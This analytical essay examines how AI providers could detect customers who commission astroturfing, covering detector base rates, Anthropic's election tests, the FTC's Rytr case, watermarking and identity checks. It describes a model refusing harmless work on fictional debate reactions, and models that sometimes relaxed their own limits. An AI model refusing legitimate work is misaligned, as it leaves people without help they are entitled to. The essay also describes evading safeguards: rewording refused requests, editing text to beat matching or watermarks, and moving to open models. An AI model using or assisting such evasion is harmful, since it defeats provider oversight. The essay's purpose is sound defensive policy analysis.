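Suppose 10,000 accounts regularly ask a model for large batches of short first-person messages in many voices. Of these, 100 belong to people who write for fake accounts, and the other 9,900 belong to agencies, campaigns and brands. The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

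If 100 of a provider's 10,000 accounts are deceptive, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. The detector's likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a flag raises the odds that an account is deceptive from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. If only 10 of the accounts were deceptive, the same detector would produce 9 correct flags and about 500 false ones.

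Whether 495 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the provider does next. An honest agency can read a reminder about disclosure rules in a few seconds, but it could lose the client if its account is suspended in the last week of a campaign. If the provider wants to catch 90% of deceivers and have nine in ten flagged accounts be deceptive, it can flag only about 0.1% of honest accounts, or ten of them.

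Suppose the provider ignores the detector and looks only for a stated wish to conceal, such as "nobody must realise these all come from us". Say 30% of the deceptive accounts write something like this, and so do 0.1% of the others, perhaps because they are writing a novel or training staff to recognise fakes. The provider flags about 30 deceptive accounts and 10 honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 300, and three-quarters of the flagged accounts are deceptive.

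But this rule misses 70 of the 100 deceivers. Among the 9,960 accounts that never state such a wish, 0.7% are deceptive, compared with 1% of all accounts, so not stating one is almost no evidence either way.

Multiplying 18 by 300 to combine the two clues is valid only if the clues are independent within each group. They probably aren't, because a detector that reads the requests will often have flagged an account for its user's stated wish to conceal. Multiplying would then count that evidence twice.

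### If unlabelled paid posts count as deception

So far, "deceptive" has meant writing for fake accounts. A stricter definition that included unlabeled paid promotion would cover far more customers, because most of the paid promotion that researchers have measured has no clear label. Suppose 4,900 of the other 9,900 customer accounts write for real people who are paid and won't label their posts. Counting these accounts as deceptive raises the total from 100 to 5,000 of the 10,000 accounts, and the base rate from 1% to 50%.

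The detector was trained to recognise fake accounts, and these 4,900 customers make the same requests as marketers whose ambassadors do label their posts, so it still flags 5% of them. It flags the same 585 accounts in total, but 335 of these now count as deceptive, which raises the share of correct flags from 15% to 57%.

The 57% is only seven points above the 50% a provider would get by picking accounts at random, and the detector now misses 4,665 deceptive accounts. A provider could still publish the 57% as a great improvement, which would be misleading.

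| Evidence, and who counts as deceptive | Deceptive accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Deceptive share of flagged accounts | Deceptive accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector; writers for fake accounts | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Stated wish to conceal; writers for fake accounts | 30 | 10 | 75% | 70 |
| Detector; writers for fake accounts or for unlabelled paid posts | 335 | 250 | 57% | 4,665 |

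A detector's reported accuracy therefore means little unless the provider also reports the base rate and its definition of deception. The broader definition can also be unfair to a marketing team that tells its ambassadors to label their posts, because the team may still be counted among the 5,000 if the ambassadors don't.

### What the wording gives away

An instruction to hide the sponsor is the best clue a request is likely to contain, but many innocent instructions resemble it. "Don't make it sound like an advert" is ordinary advice to a copywriter, and "Leave out our name" may only mean that the name already appears above the post. If a provider treated these as a wish to conceal the sponsor, the share of honest accounts that seemed to give such an instruction would be many times the 0.1% in the example, and the likelihood ratio would fall sharply.

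Deceivers can also stop giving such instructions once they hear that providers search for them, and still get the comments they want.

Invented first-hand experience is a weaker clue than it seems, because models invent details for honest people too. The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, an AI writing service, gives an example from 2021 or later. A user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool returned a review by a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The user might have owned a dog and might have corrected the draft afterward. A request with supporting material, such as notes from a customer's phone call, looks more honest, but anybody can make up the notes.

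The clue is stronger when the request couldn't plausibly match any set of real experiences. One person who asks for 50 reviews of the same roofer by 50 satisfied customers can't be describing her own experience. She might be collecting real feedback for the firm, but then she would probably have some to include in the request. Invented comments on a bus levy are more ambiguous, because a campaign can use them without publishing them.

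A shop's customer service team or a candidate's press office will routinely send requests that include a stranger's post and ask for a reply. A request for 30 replies to one news story, each in a different voice, is harder to explain, since a brand normally needs only one reply from its own account. But a campaign could still be preparing suggestions for 30 real volunteers, and the request may not mention them.

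A "paid for by" line is the closest thing to a disclosure that a provider could see in a request. Suppose 20% of honest political customers ask for one in the text, while the others rely on a footer or a platform label, and only 2% of deceivers ask for one. A deceiver's request is then about 1.2 times as likely to lack the line as an honest customer's (0.98 ÷ 0.80). If 1% of these customers are deceivers, a missing line raises the chance of deception from 1% to about 1.2%, which is too small a change to justify treating anyone differently.

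The presence of a disclosure line is reassuring, with a ratio of 0.1, but a deceiver who knows this can ask for the line and delete it before posting. If 20% of deceivers did so, the ratio would be 1 and the line would have no value as evidence. A provider that rewarded customers for including the line would give deceivers a reason to do this. A provider could instead have its model add a disclosure to every draft, which would help forgetful people, but deceivers could delete that too.

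### Anthropic's election tests

In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic reports testing whether its models tell legitimate election requests from harmful ones. The test used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. A model passed if it refused a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all but one (99.8%).

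These are good results for requests that differ in wording. Each request had a correct answer the testers could work out from the text. The test couldn't include the two levy customers, because they sent the same words and no single response would be right for both.

Half the requests in the test were harmful, a far higher share than in the 10,000-account example. A model that refuses none of 300 legitimate requests could still have a true error rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Applied to 9,900 honest accounts, a 1% error rate would produce 99 false alarms, about as many as there are deceivers. The test also measured only the model's replies, not whether Anthropic's separate monitoring would detect an account or what users did with the text.

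Anthropic also simulated influence operations over several turns of conversation, with tactics such as fake personas and deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. The company also asked models to plan and run whole campaigns without human help. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. This result is reassuring about customers who want a model to run the operation, but it has little bearing on those who want only the comments.

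Later tests came closer to the difficult cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes 12 election scenarios in which simulated users gradually escalate their requests. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of 120 conversations. Anthropic's reviewers also noted that the model had refused to write fictional people's reactions to a debate, on the grounds that somebody could use them as templates for astroturfing.

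Anthropic counts that refusal as an improvement. It would have stopped the man with 200 accounts, at least for a while, but it would also have stopped a press office that wanted to guess how different voters would react to the debate. Anthropic's usage policy forbids invented personas only if somebody means to mislead people with them, so scoring the refusal as correct in effect assumes that the person asking meant to mislead.

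The system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has a more encouraging example. Anthropic built 16 new scenarios about influence operations, many involving ordinary-looking tasks such as editing copy or sorting posts. In one case the model helped write messages for a social media campaign but refused to produce a coordinated posting schedule or fill in past activity for the accounts, which would have disguised them as independent voices.

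That seems a sensible place to stop, because an honest campaign has no use for a made-up account history. But the user already had his messages, and an operator with convincing accounts would have needed nothing more. Reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set.

The simulated users in these scenarios revealed their deceptive intent gradually, because testers could not grade the model's response otherwise. A careful copywriter for a fake-account network has no reason to reveal hers, so the pass rates don't measure how often she would succeed.

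The difficulty remains when a provider looks at many conversations together. Anthropic used Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics, to study election-related use during the week of the 2024 US election. Such a tool can show that requests for comments on a bus levy have suddenly multiplied, but it would put both levy customers in the same topic.

### What platforms can see

Researchers have had more success with evidence from the accounts that publish the messages. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, looked for two simple patterns on Twitter. In "co-tweeting", two accounts post the same message within one minute of each other. In "co-retweeting", two accounts retweet the same post from a third account within one minute of each other, and the researchers counted only pairs that did so at least ten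 times.

The reasoning comes from the economics of employment. The organizer of an astroturfing campaign wants its accounts to look like hundreds of different people, but the workers have little reason to make the effort and are hard to supervise. They copy and paste, use software that posts from several accounts at once, and stop posting at the end of the working day. Supporters of a real movement also copy each other, but because they are responding to friends, they tend to post at different times and in more varied words.

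The researchers assembled 46 campaigns, nearly all from Twitter's own public releases, and applied the method to the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. It found 74% of each campaign's accounts on average. It found over 80% of the accounts in the Russian operation aimed at the United States, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary users.

To make the comparison fairly hard, the researchers matched each fake account with an ordinary one in the target country that tweeted about as often. In a second comparison, they chose people who used the same hashtags during the same period. They also tried the method on a German campaign in which influencers and members of the public encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants coordinated openly to some extent, but their tweets showed the two patterns about as little as randomly chosen users' tweets did.

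A ratio of 80% to 1% is much better than the invented detector's 90% to 5%, but by Bayes' rule, if 1% of the accounts in a debate were fake, only about 45% of the flagged accounts would be fake. A platform can improve on this by looking at how the flagged accounts connect, because fake accounts formed large clusters in every campaign and ordinary users formed small ones or none. GESIS's *It’s not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), by the same team, says that single accounts may reveal little and that the real hints come from groups.

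The results may be circular, because if Twitter found the campaigns with a similar method, the researchers would find the same patterns. They doubt that Twitter did, partly because it released one Iranian campaign in batches months apart even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted. They also included a South Korean campaign whose account names came from the laptops of secret service agents.

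A bigger problem today is that the data ends in February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Co-tweeting depends on repeated text, and anyone can now have a model write a different version for each account. The provider sees the request for variety but not the accounts that post the results, and the platform can no longer link those accounts by their repeated text. Co-retweeting doesn't depend on wording, so that pattern could survive, and so could the pattern of activity during office hours. A provider can also see whether requests arrive during office hours, but honest agencies work those hours too.

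Even on a platform, these methods detect coordination but not concealment. A search for co-tweeting might well have flagged Michael Bloomberg's paid organisers, who posted identical messages, whether or not their profiles named their employer. The platform could then have checked their profiles and posts for a disclosure, but a provider has no profiles to check.

### Is a record of mass production the same as knowledge?

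A provider that can't tell which customers are deceptive may still have records of a customer who generated tens of thousands of texts. The FTC's case against Rytr raised the question of whether such records make the provider responsible.

Rytr offered 43 kinds of writing, including emails, story plots and search adverts. In April 2021 it added "Testimonial & Review". Users chose a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts, which they could copy and post elsewhere. For $29 a month, they could generate as many as they liked.

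The FTC took its figures from Rytr's records. Twenty-four subscribers each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 generated over 1,000 and 630 generated over 100. One produced more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

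In September 2024, the commission accused Rytr of breaking section 5 of the FTC Act by giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and by offering unlimited reviews of this kind, which it called an unfair practice in itself. It argued that the service had virtually no legitimate use. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case, saying the tool would likely be used for "streamlined creation of misleading and fraudulent reviews".

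Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the final order in December 2024 by three votes to two.

### The dissents

The two Republican commissioners who voted against the case, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, wrote dissents that the Federal Register (2024) reprinted. Both pointed out that the commission had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak added that the complaint did not allege that Rytr tracked or knew what users did with their drafts.

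Holyoak also defended the tool as a drafting aid. A dog owner who reads an invented line about shedding may remember that her own dog has started to shed more, and may correct the draft to warn other buyers. Holyoak questioned the volume figures because the complaint mostly didn't give the period they covered, and a hundred reviews over three years is fewer than one a week.

Ferguson argued that the commission's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He accepted that a supplier can be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use it to deceive. He compared Rytr with a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm. A court held the clockmaker liable because it knew the firm was using the name to mislead buyers and did nothing.

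According to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, the industry group TechNet made a similar argument about knowledge. The FTC answered that its case was "narrowly focused" on the facts and cited the subscribers with more than 10,000 reviews.

The dissenters were right that drafting a review is not itself deceptive, and their point about missing evidence of publication is strong. Their account of innocent use is less convincing for the heaviest users. The dog owner has no need for 83,000 reviews, and nobody can carefully correct 1,260 handbag reviews a day. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that several of the high-volume examples seemed likely to be fake if anyone had used them. The comparison with pencils also leaves out the fact that a pencil maker keeps no record of what its customers write.

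### The order of December 2025

On 22 December 2025, according to the FTC, the commission cancelled the settlement. Ferguson was now its chairman, and the vote was 2–0. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three established routes by which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and rejects each of them for Rytr:

- **False marketing material.** A supplier is liable if it gives sellers deceptive material that they pass on to consumers. The commission found no allegation that Rytr itself had created such material, only that customers might have used its tool to do so.
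- **An inherently deceptive product.** Older cases concerned things such as mislabelled art. Rytr's tool had an honest use, since a customer could edit a first draft of her own review.
- **Knowledge.** A supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break section 5. The commission acknowledged the records of hundreds or thousands of reviews per user, but found no allegation that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had used them to deceive, or had even published them.

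The commission also rejected the unfairness charge. It found that the complaint had not shown a likely injury to consumers and had left out the benefits of a tool that helps people write quickly.

On this view, a large number of texts doesn't show that a provider knew of deception. Even 83,000 reviews weren't enough, and 240 versions of a campaign email are weaker evidence. A review is supposed to report one person's experience, so thousands from one account need explaining, while a campaign has an obvious honest reason to ask for many versions of an email.

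The order doesn't protect a provider that has better evidence than volume. If a customer writes that he will post the reviews from fake accounts, and the provider's staff read this and keep serving him, it seems the provider could be liable based on its knowledge. Liability is less clear if the statement is in the provider's logs but nobody there has read it. "Reason to know" presumably prevents a company from escaping liability just by refusing to look, but the order doesn't specify how much a provider has to read, or how likely deception must be before the provider has reason to know of it.

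### How much weight the Rytr order can bear

No court ruled on the 2024 order or its cancellation. Rytr settled the original case without a trial and later consented to the cancellation, so nobody before the commission had an interest in defending the order. Holyoak had warned in her dissent against using settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject, but an agency's decision to drop a theory without a contest doesn't show that the theory was wrong.

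The FTC had a political reason to look at the case again. One of its stated grounds was the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. A future commission with different members could return to the 2024 view, perhaps with the examples of published reviews that the dissenters found missing.

The order is also narrow. The commission judged only what its earlier complaint had alleged, not everything that Rytr's records might have shown. It considered only section 5, not Part 465, the rule on fake reviews, which took effect a month after the complaint. Britain has a separate ban on "facilitating" fake reviews, and an American decision about what Rytr knew would not bind a British regulator.

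## What could a provider check besides the requests?

The facts missing from a request are usually recorded elsewhere. An agency's contracts name the client that pays, and a social media platform has the login history of the accounts that post. A provider could ask its customers for some of this information or look for the published messages. It could also stop trying to learn about disclosure and instead limit something it can already see.

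### Checking who the customer is

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask a business for its legal name, address, registration number and official documents, and an individual for a government ID and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned customer to come back. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases". A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access she already had, so the check mainly controls access to particular products and models, and ordinary copywriting can continue without it.

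The checks are stricter where the model could do more damage. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme for people who do authorised defensive security work. Individual members must pass a government ID check, and since September they have also needed a login key stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

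Advertising offers the best evidence of what identity checks achieve. Carrier Management (2025) reprinted a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. In Meta's tests, scam adverts fell by as much as 29% in the few markets that made verification compulsory. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in adverts for investment scams, but it also scanned adverts with its own AI and opened a portal for complaints. Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries. An AI provider should expect something similar, since a customer it turns away can go to a competitor.

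Checking company registration would probably have less effect on fake-account work than on scams, because many scammers can't show a real registration but a marketing firm can. Comm&Sense, the Philippine firm that OpenAI linked to "High Five", could presumably have passed such a check.

An identity check also identifies only the customer, who may be working for somebody else. An AI provider that verifies an agency doesn't learn who the agency's clients are. Google's *Apply for Election Ads verification* addresses this problem by requiring an agency to verify as the party or candidate it advertises for.

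California may have limited these checks. SB 1000, which amended the state's AI Transparency Act in September 2026, bars providers from requiring more personal information for access than is "strictly necessary" to comply with the act, according to the final text on CalMatters (2026). Since the act is about marking AI content, a literal reading could stop a provider from demanding a copywriter's passport. The limit may not apply to a company's registration number, which is less obviously personal information.

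### Asking for a signed promise

A provider could ask customers to state in writing who will publish the messages, whether anyone pays those people, and where the disclosure will appear. No provider seems to ask marketing customers for all of this, but some ask what the model is for. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, most first-time users of Anthropic's models must describe their intended use and give a website address. They get access as soon as they submit the form, before anyone could read it.

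US phone networks want more detail before they carry mass texts. A campaign has to explain what the texts are for and submit at least two sample messages that include its name, according to the texting company Prompt. Businesses may also need to prove that recipients agreed to get the texts, according to Faegre Drinker's *Launching Text Campaigns* (2025), and the networks are likely to reject incomplete applications.

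The man with 200 accounts would lie on such a form, but a promise may influence a registered agency with money to lose. OpenAI's terms for its cybersecurity programme allow it to make a customer pay damages and legal costs if the customer's misuse of its access leads to a third-party claim. A similar clause could make an agency more wary of a client who wants secrecy.

The form could also help honest customers by making a bike company's marketing team consider how its ambassadors will label their posts. The team can't guarantee what 300 other people will do, so it would be fairer for the form to ask what the team has told them. Some agencies would still have trouble answering, because they have promised to keep their clients' names confidential.

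### Adding the disclosure to every draft

For most election advert formats, Google generates a "Paid for by" line from the information the advertiser gave when verifying its identity. The line appears in the advert itself on Google Search, but YouTube viewers have to open the "Why this ad?" menu to see it. Compliance was much higher with YouTube's automatic label for commission links, which is another reason to think that defaults help.

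Google can add a disclosure line to an advert because it publishes the advert and has the advertiser's name. An AI provider only supplies a draft, and it often won't know what the line should say. "The campaign paid me to post this" would be false for an unpaid supporter and pointless on the campaign's own account. The line also takes up space, since "Paid for by Yes on Buses" uses 24 of the 30 characters in a Google search headline.

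A better default might be for the model to ask whether the account holders are being paid when a customer wants posts for other people's accounts, and to add a disclosure line if the customer says yes. A marketer who wants to hide the payment can still answer no.

California's AI Transparency Act required large providers to offer users a visible label for AI images, video and audio from August 2026, but SB 1000 removed that requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Becker, who warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. Payment labels could have the same effect. If most paid posts carried one, readers might put more trust in a paid post whose label somebody had removed.

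### Looking for the published text

Searching for the published text is the only measure that could regularly show a provider the disclosure. The provider would keep a record of what its model wrote, find the same words on a public page, and check whether the post has a label. OpenAI's investigators did this when they found DigitSol's sets of 30 comments on Instagram. No provider appears to do it routinely for all its customers.

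Software can still match texts after small edits by cutting each one into overlapping runs of, say, five words and comparing the runs. A 40-word comment contains 36 such runs. If somebody changes one word in the middle, five runs break and 31 still match. But if they change every fifth word, eight in all, no run survives. They could do that by hand in a minute, or have a different model do it.

Advert libraries are easier to search than the whole internet, but they are a poor place to look for deceivers. Google's political library lists only election adverts from verified advertisers, and a comment from a fake account isn't an advert, so it won't be in any library. If a customer's text matches a listed advert, that helps to clear the customer of suspicion over that one text, but the lack of a match means very little.

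Even a real advert may be hard to find. The Reuters investigation in Carrier Management describes how Meta's staff worked out which searches Japanese regulators were making in its Ad Library, ran them repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Meta replied that this wasn't misleading because it had removed the fraudulent adverts from its platforms as well. It also changed the library later to show only active adverts by default, so a provider that searched for an advert that had stopped running could wrongly conclude that it never ran.

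A published post without a label is evidence of a missing disclosure only if the provider also knows that somebody paid for it, so matching would work best together with a signed statement. If an agency has stated that its ambassadors are paid, and the provider finds 12 of their posts without a label, the provider has good evidence that they didn't disclose the payment.

### Marking the text

A provider could also build a hidden mark into everything its model writes, so that a newspaper or platform could recognise the text later. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, differently each time, and the model is slightly more likely to choose a word from the favoured half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. These make up about 50% of ordinary writing and usually a larger share of marked text.

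Suppose 70% of the words in marked text are favoured words, compared with 50% in unmarked text. A marked 40-word comment will then have about 28 favoured words, and an unmarked one about 20. If a news site treats every 40-word comment with 28 or more favoured words as AI-written, it will wrongly flag about 0.8% of human comments and miss about 42% of marked ones. The method is far more reliable for long articles, but comments from fake accounts tend to be short. Rewriting the text also weakens the mark.

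Even a perfect mark would not distinguish the levy campaign's leaflet from the 200 fake comments, because the same model wrote both. A mark could in principle include a customer number, but that number would identify the agency and not whoever hired it.

SB 1000 requires providers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio where technically feasible. The mark must include a unique identifier and show the provider, the AI system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It doesn't have to name the sponsor. Providers must also offer a free checking tool, which may not reveal personal information found in the content unless the person concerned agrees. If the system that made one of Temu's invented creators followed these rules, a viewer could find out when it made her video, but not whether Temu had paid for it.

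SB 1000 doesn't require marks in text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it is "far less clear" how to watermark text than images and video. It also warned that screenshots and editing software can strip marks from pictures, and that someone can discredit a genuine photograph by passing it through an AI system that adds a mark. OpenAI marks its images with both an invisible watermark and attached data, partly because the watermark can survive a screenshot and the data can hold more information.

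Marks can also reveal private information about people who aren't deceiving their audience. Disability Rights California pointed out that some people with conditions such as ALS use an AI voice instead of their own, so a mark could reveal their disability. National Law Review reported that the law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. After that, the mark will have to show whether the system is designed mainly for that purpose.

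### Comparing records with social platforms

A platform can see which accounts share a device, log in from the same place or post within seconds of each other. If the platform and the provider combined their records, they could connect a batch of 200 comments to 200 accounts that one person controls.

After removing a network of fake accounts, the platform could send the posts to the provider, which would search its records for the customer who generated them. This would be less intrusive than the provider sending the platform every suspicious batch, because most of those batches would come from honest customers. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan marketer shows that providers already exchange some leads with each other.

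OpenAI's public offer to the platforms is narrower and involves no data about accounts. It says it is happy to work with social media companies that want to use marks of AI origin when they decide which civic content to recommend. A platform that relied on such marks could give less reach to an honest campaign's AI-made poster than to a real photograph posted by a fake account.

A deceiver can get around an exchange of account data by posting on small forums and newspaper sites that don't take part, or by giving each account its own phone, as Doublespeed did. The platform can also confirm that Priya is a real person without learning that her employer asked her to post. Honest agencies would mainly worry about confidentiality, since an agency that has chosen a rival's model may not want Google or Meta to see its unpublished copy.

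### Limiting what the provider can see

A provider can count texts and see whether a customer has connected the model to a service that sends bulk email, which OpenAI forbids for campaign messages. OpenAI's limits on campaign messaging don't depend on any of the missing facts.

A limit on scale would stop an operation with thousands of automated accounts more easily than a small one. The man with 200 accounts needs only 29 comments a day to finish in a week. Many honest copywriters ask for more than that in a morning, and a limit low enough to stop him would stop nearly every campaign. He can also paste the comments in by hand, so he doesn't need a connection to a distribution tool.

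The ban on distribution tools also removes a possible source of evidence. If a campaign could connect the model only to an email service that puts the sender's verified name in every footer, the provider would know that each of those emails had a disclosure. US phone networks already use a similar approach for political texts. Bandwidth's *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging* explains that since 17 February 2026 a political committee has needed a token from Campaign Verify to send mass texts from any of the three types of number that businesses use. Campaign Verify is a non-profit that checks the committee against its official election filings.

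### An agency with 40 clients

Suppose a provider that allows campaign messages adopts all the checks except the limit on scale. One of its customers is an agency that works for 30 businesses, six advocacy groups and four candidates. In October the agency generates 10,000 texts. The numbers here and in the table below are invented.

The provider first verifies the agency and then, like Google, each client. Checking the 40 clients costs $800 at $20 each, the lowest price Meta was quoted for verifying advertisers. The four candidates can also show a Campaign Verify token, and the agency needs one for each race, according to Prompt's *Understanding 10DLC for Political Texting*. The other 36 clients can't get one. Prompt's *What is Campaign Verify?* lists charities, businesses and the non-profits that do much of America's issue advocacy as ineligible.

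Each client then signs a statement. The bike company writes that 50 employees will post its captions and disclose their jobs. An advocacy group that supports the bus levy writes that 100 unpaid supporters will post its messages. The model adds "I work for them" to the employees' captions and nothing to the supporters' messages. A month later, the provider searches for all 10,000 texts and asks the platforms about the accounts that posted them.

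| Where the texts turn up | Number | What the provider learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert libraries | 2,500 | Which client placed each advert | Who funds that client |
| Clients' own accounts | 1,000 | Which client is speaking | Who funds that client |
| Bike company employees' accounts | 50 | 38 disclose the job and 12 don't | Whether the 12 forgot or the company told them to delete the line |
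| Levy supporters' accounts | 100 | The accounts seem to belong to 100 real people | Whether anybody pays them |
| Nowhere | 6,350 | Nothing | Whether anyone published them, and under what name |

The provider has found 12 missing disclosures that it could not have found from the requests, and it can ask the agency to get them fixed. But the levy group's statement, its captions and the accounts would look the same whether or not the group secretly paid its supporters. A contract like the ones Chorus used would stop the supporters from telling anybody.

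Most of the 6,350 unmatched texts are probably discarded drafts, emails and leaflets, but some could be letters sent in residents' names without consent. If an agency employee reworded 200 of the texts and posted them from fake accounts, they would make up about 3% of the unmatched texts, and the provider would have no reason to pick them out. The scheme is therefore quite good at finding carelessness and clearing customers who publish openly, but much worse at catching people who plan to deceive.

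### What honest users would pay

To match texts, a provider has to keep the drafts or fingerprints of them. Stored drafts could expose attacks that a campaign decided not to make, or a story that a patients' group drafted about a member who later withdrew it. Fingerprints are safer to store than full texts, but anyone who obtained them could still test whether a customer had written a particular sentence. Matching won't work for customers whose contracts forbid the provider to keep drafts at all.

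Identity checks are a bigger threat to people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Margaret McIntyre could have verified herself to a provider and still left her name off her leaflets. But the check creates a record connecting a customer to what she wrote, which is a risk if she criticises her government or her employer. Anthropic leaves ID photos with a specialist company and says it uses them only to confirm customers' identities and to meet its legal and safety obligations, but it will hand over identity data if a valid legal demand requires it. A provider could reduce the danger by verifying only customers who want very large batches, though the man who needs 29 comments a day would then escape the check too.

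Small campaigns would find the delays harder than the fees. A token from Campaign Verify costs $95 and lasts for an election cycle, and approval takes two business days at most. But if the PIN comes by post, a campaign may wait another five to ten business days. *How to verify your campaign*, a guide for candidates who use GoodParty.org, calls the process simple but warns that its exact requirements can cause problems. Google's election check can involve two steps, each taking up to five business days, and an advertiser that changes its legal name has to start again. A large agency can plan for these delays, but a volunteer running a school board campaign may discover the rule two weeks before the vote.

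### Dean.Bot and the move to open models

Some customers who dislike a provider's rules can switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, such as Meta's Llama. We Deserve Better, a super PAC that supported Dean Phillips for the Democratic presidential nomination, tried this in January 2024. It had hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which used ChatGPT to talk to voters in an imitation of Phillips's voice. The bot's website stated that the bot was an AI and could get things wrong.

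The group asked for the bot to be moved to open-source software before OpenAI's ban, although news reports sometimes give the impression that the ban caused the move. According to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024), Matt Krisiloff, one of the group's founders, told the Washington Post that he had told Delphi to replace ChatGPT in the bot with open-source technology after the newspaper asked him about OpenAI's rules. The new version stayed online until late on the Friday, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account for political campaigning and for impersonating somebody without consent. Delphi then switched the bot off and banned all political customers from its platform.

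Replacing the model thus seems to have been quick, and the group had money for it. It had received $1 million from the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. The project ended because the contractor withdrew, even though the bot no longer used OpenAI's model. A provider's rules can therefore still have some effect on a former customer if the customer's contractors want to keep their own accounts.

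One openly labelled bot is weak evidence of what deceivers would do. Some deceivers tolerate a lot of inconvenience before they leave. BBS Bilisim, for example, reworded the requests that Claude refused and carried on. But someone who only needs 40-word comments doesn't need a very capable model, since GPT-3 was already good enough to write letters to state legislators in 2020. If strict checks lead such a person to run a model on their own computer, they can turn off any hidden mark, and the provider no longer sees the sales pitches and staff instructions that have exposed many similar firms.
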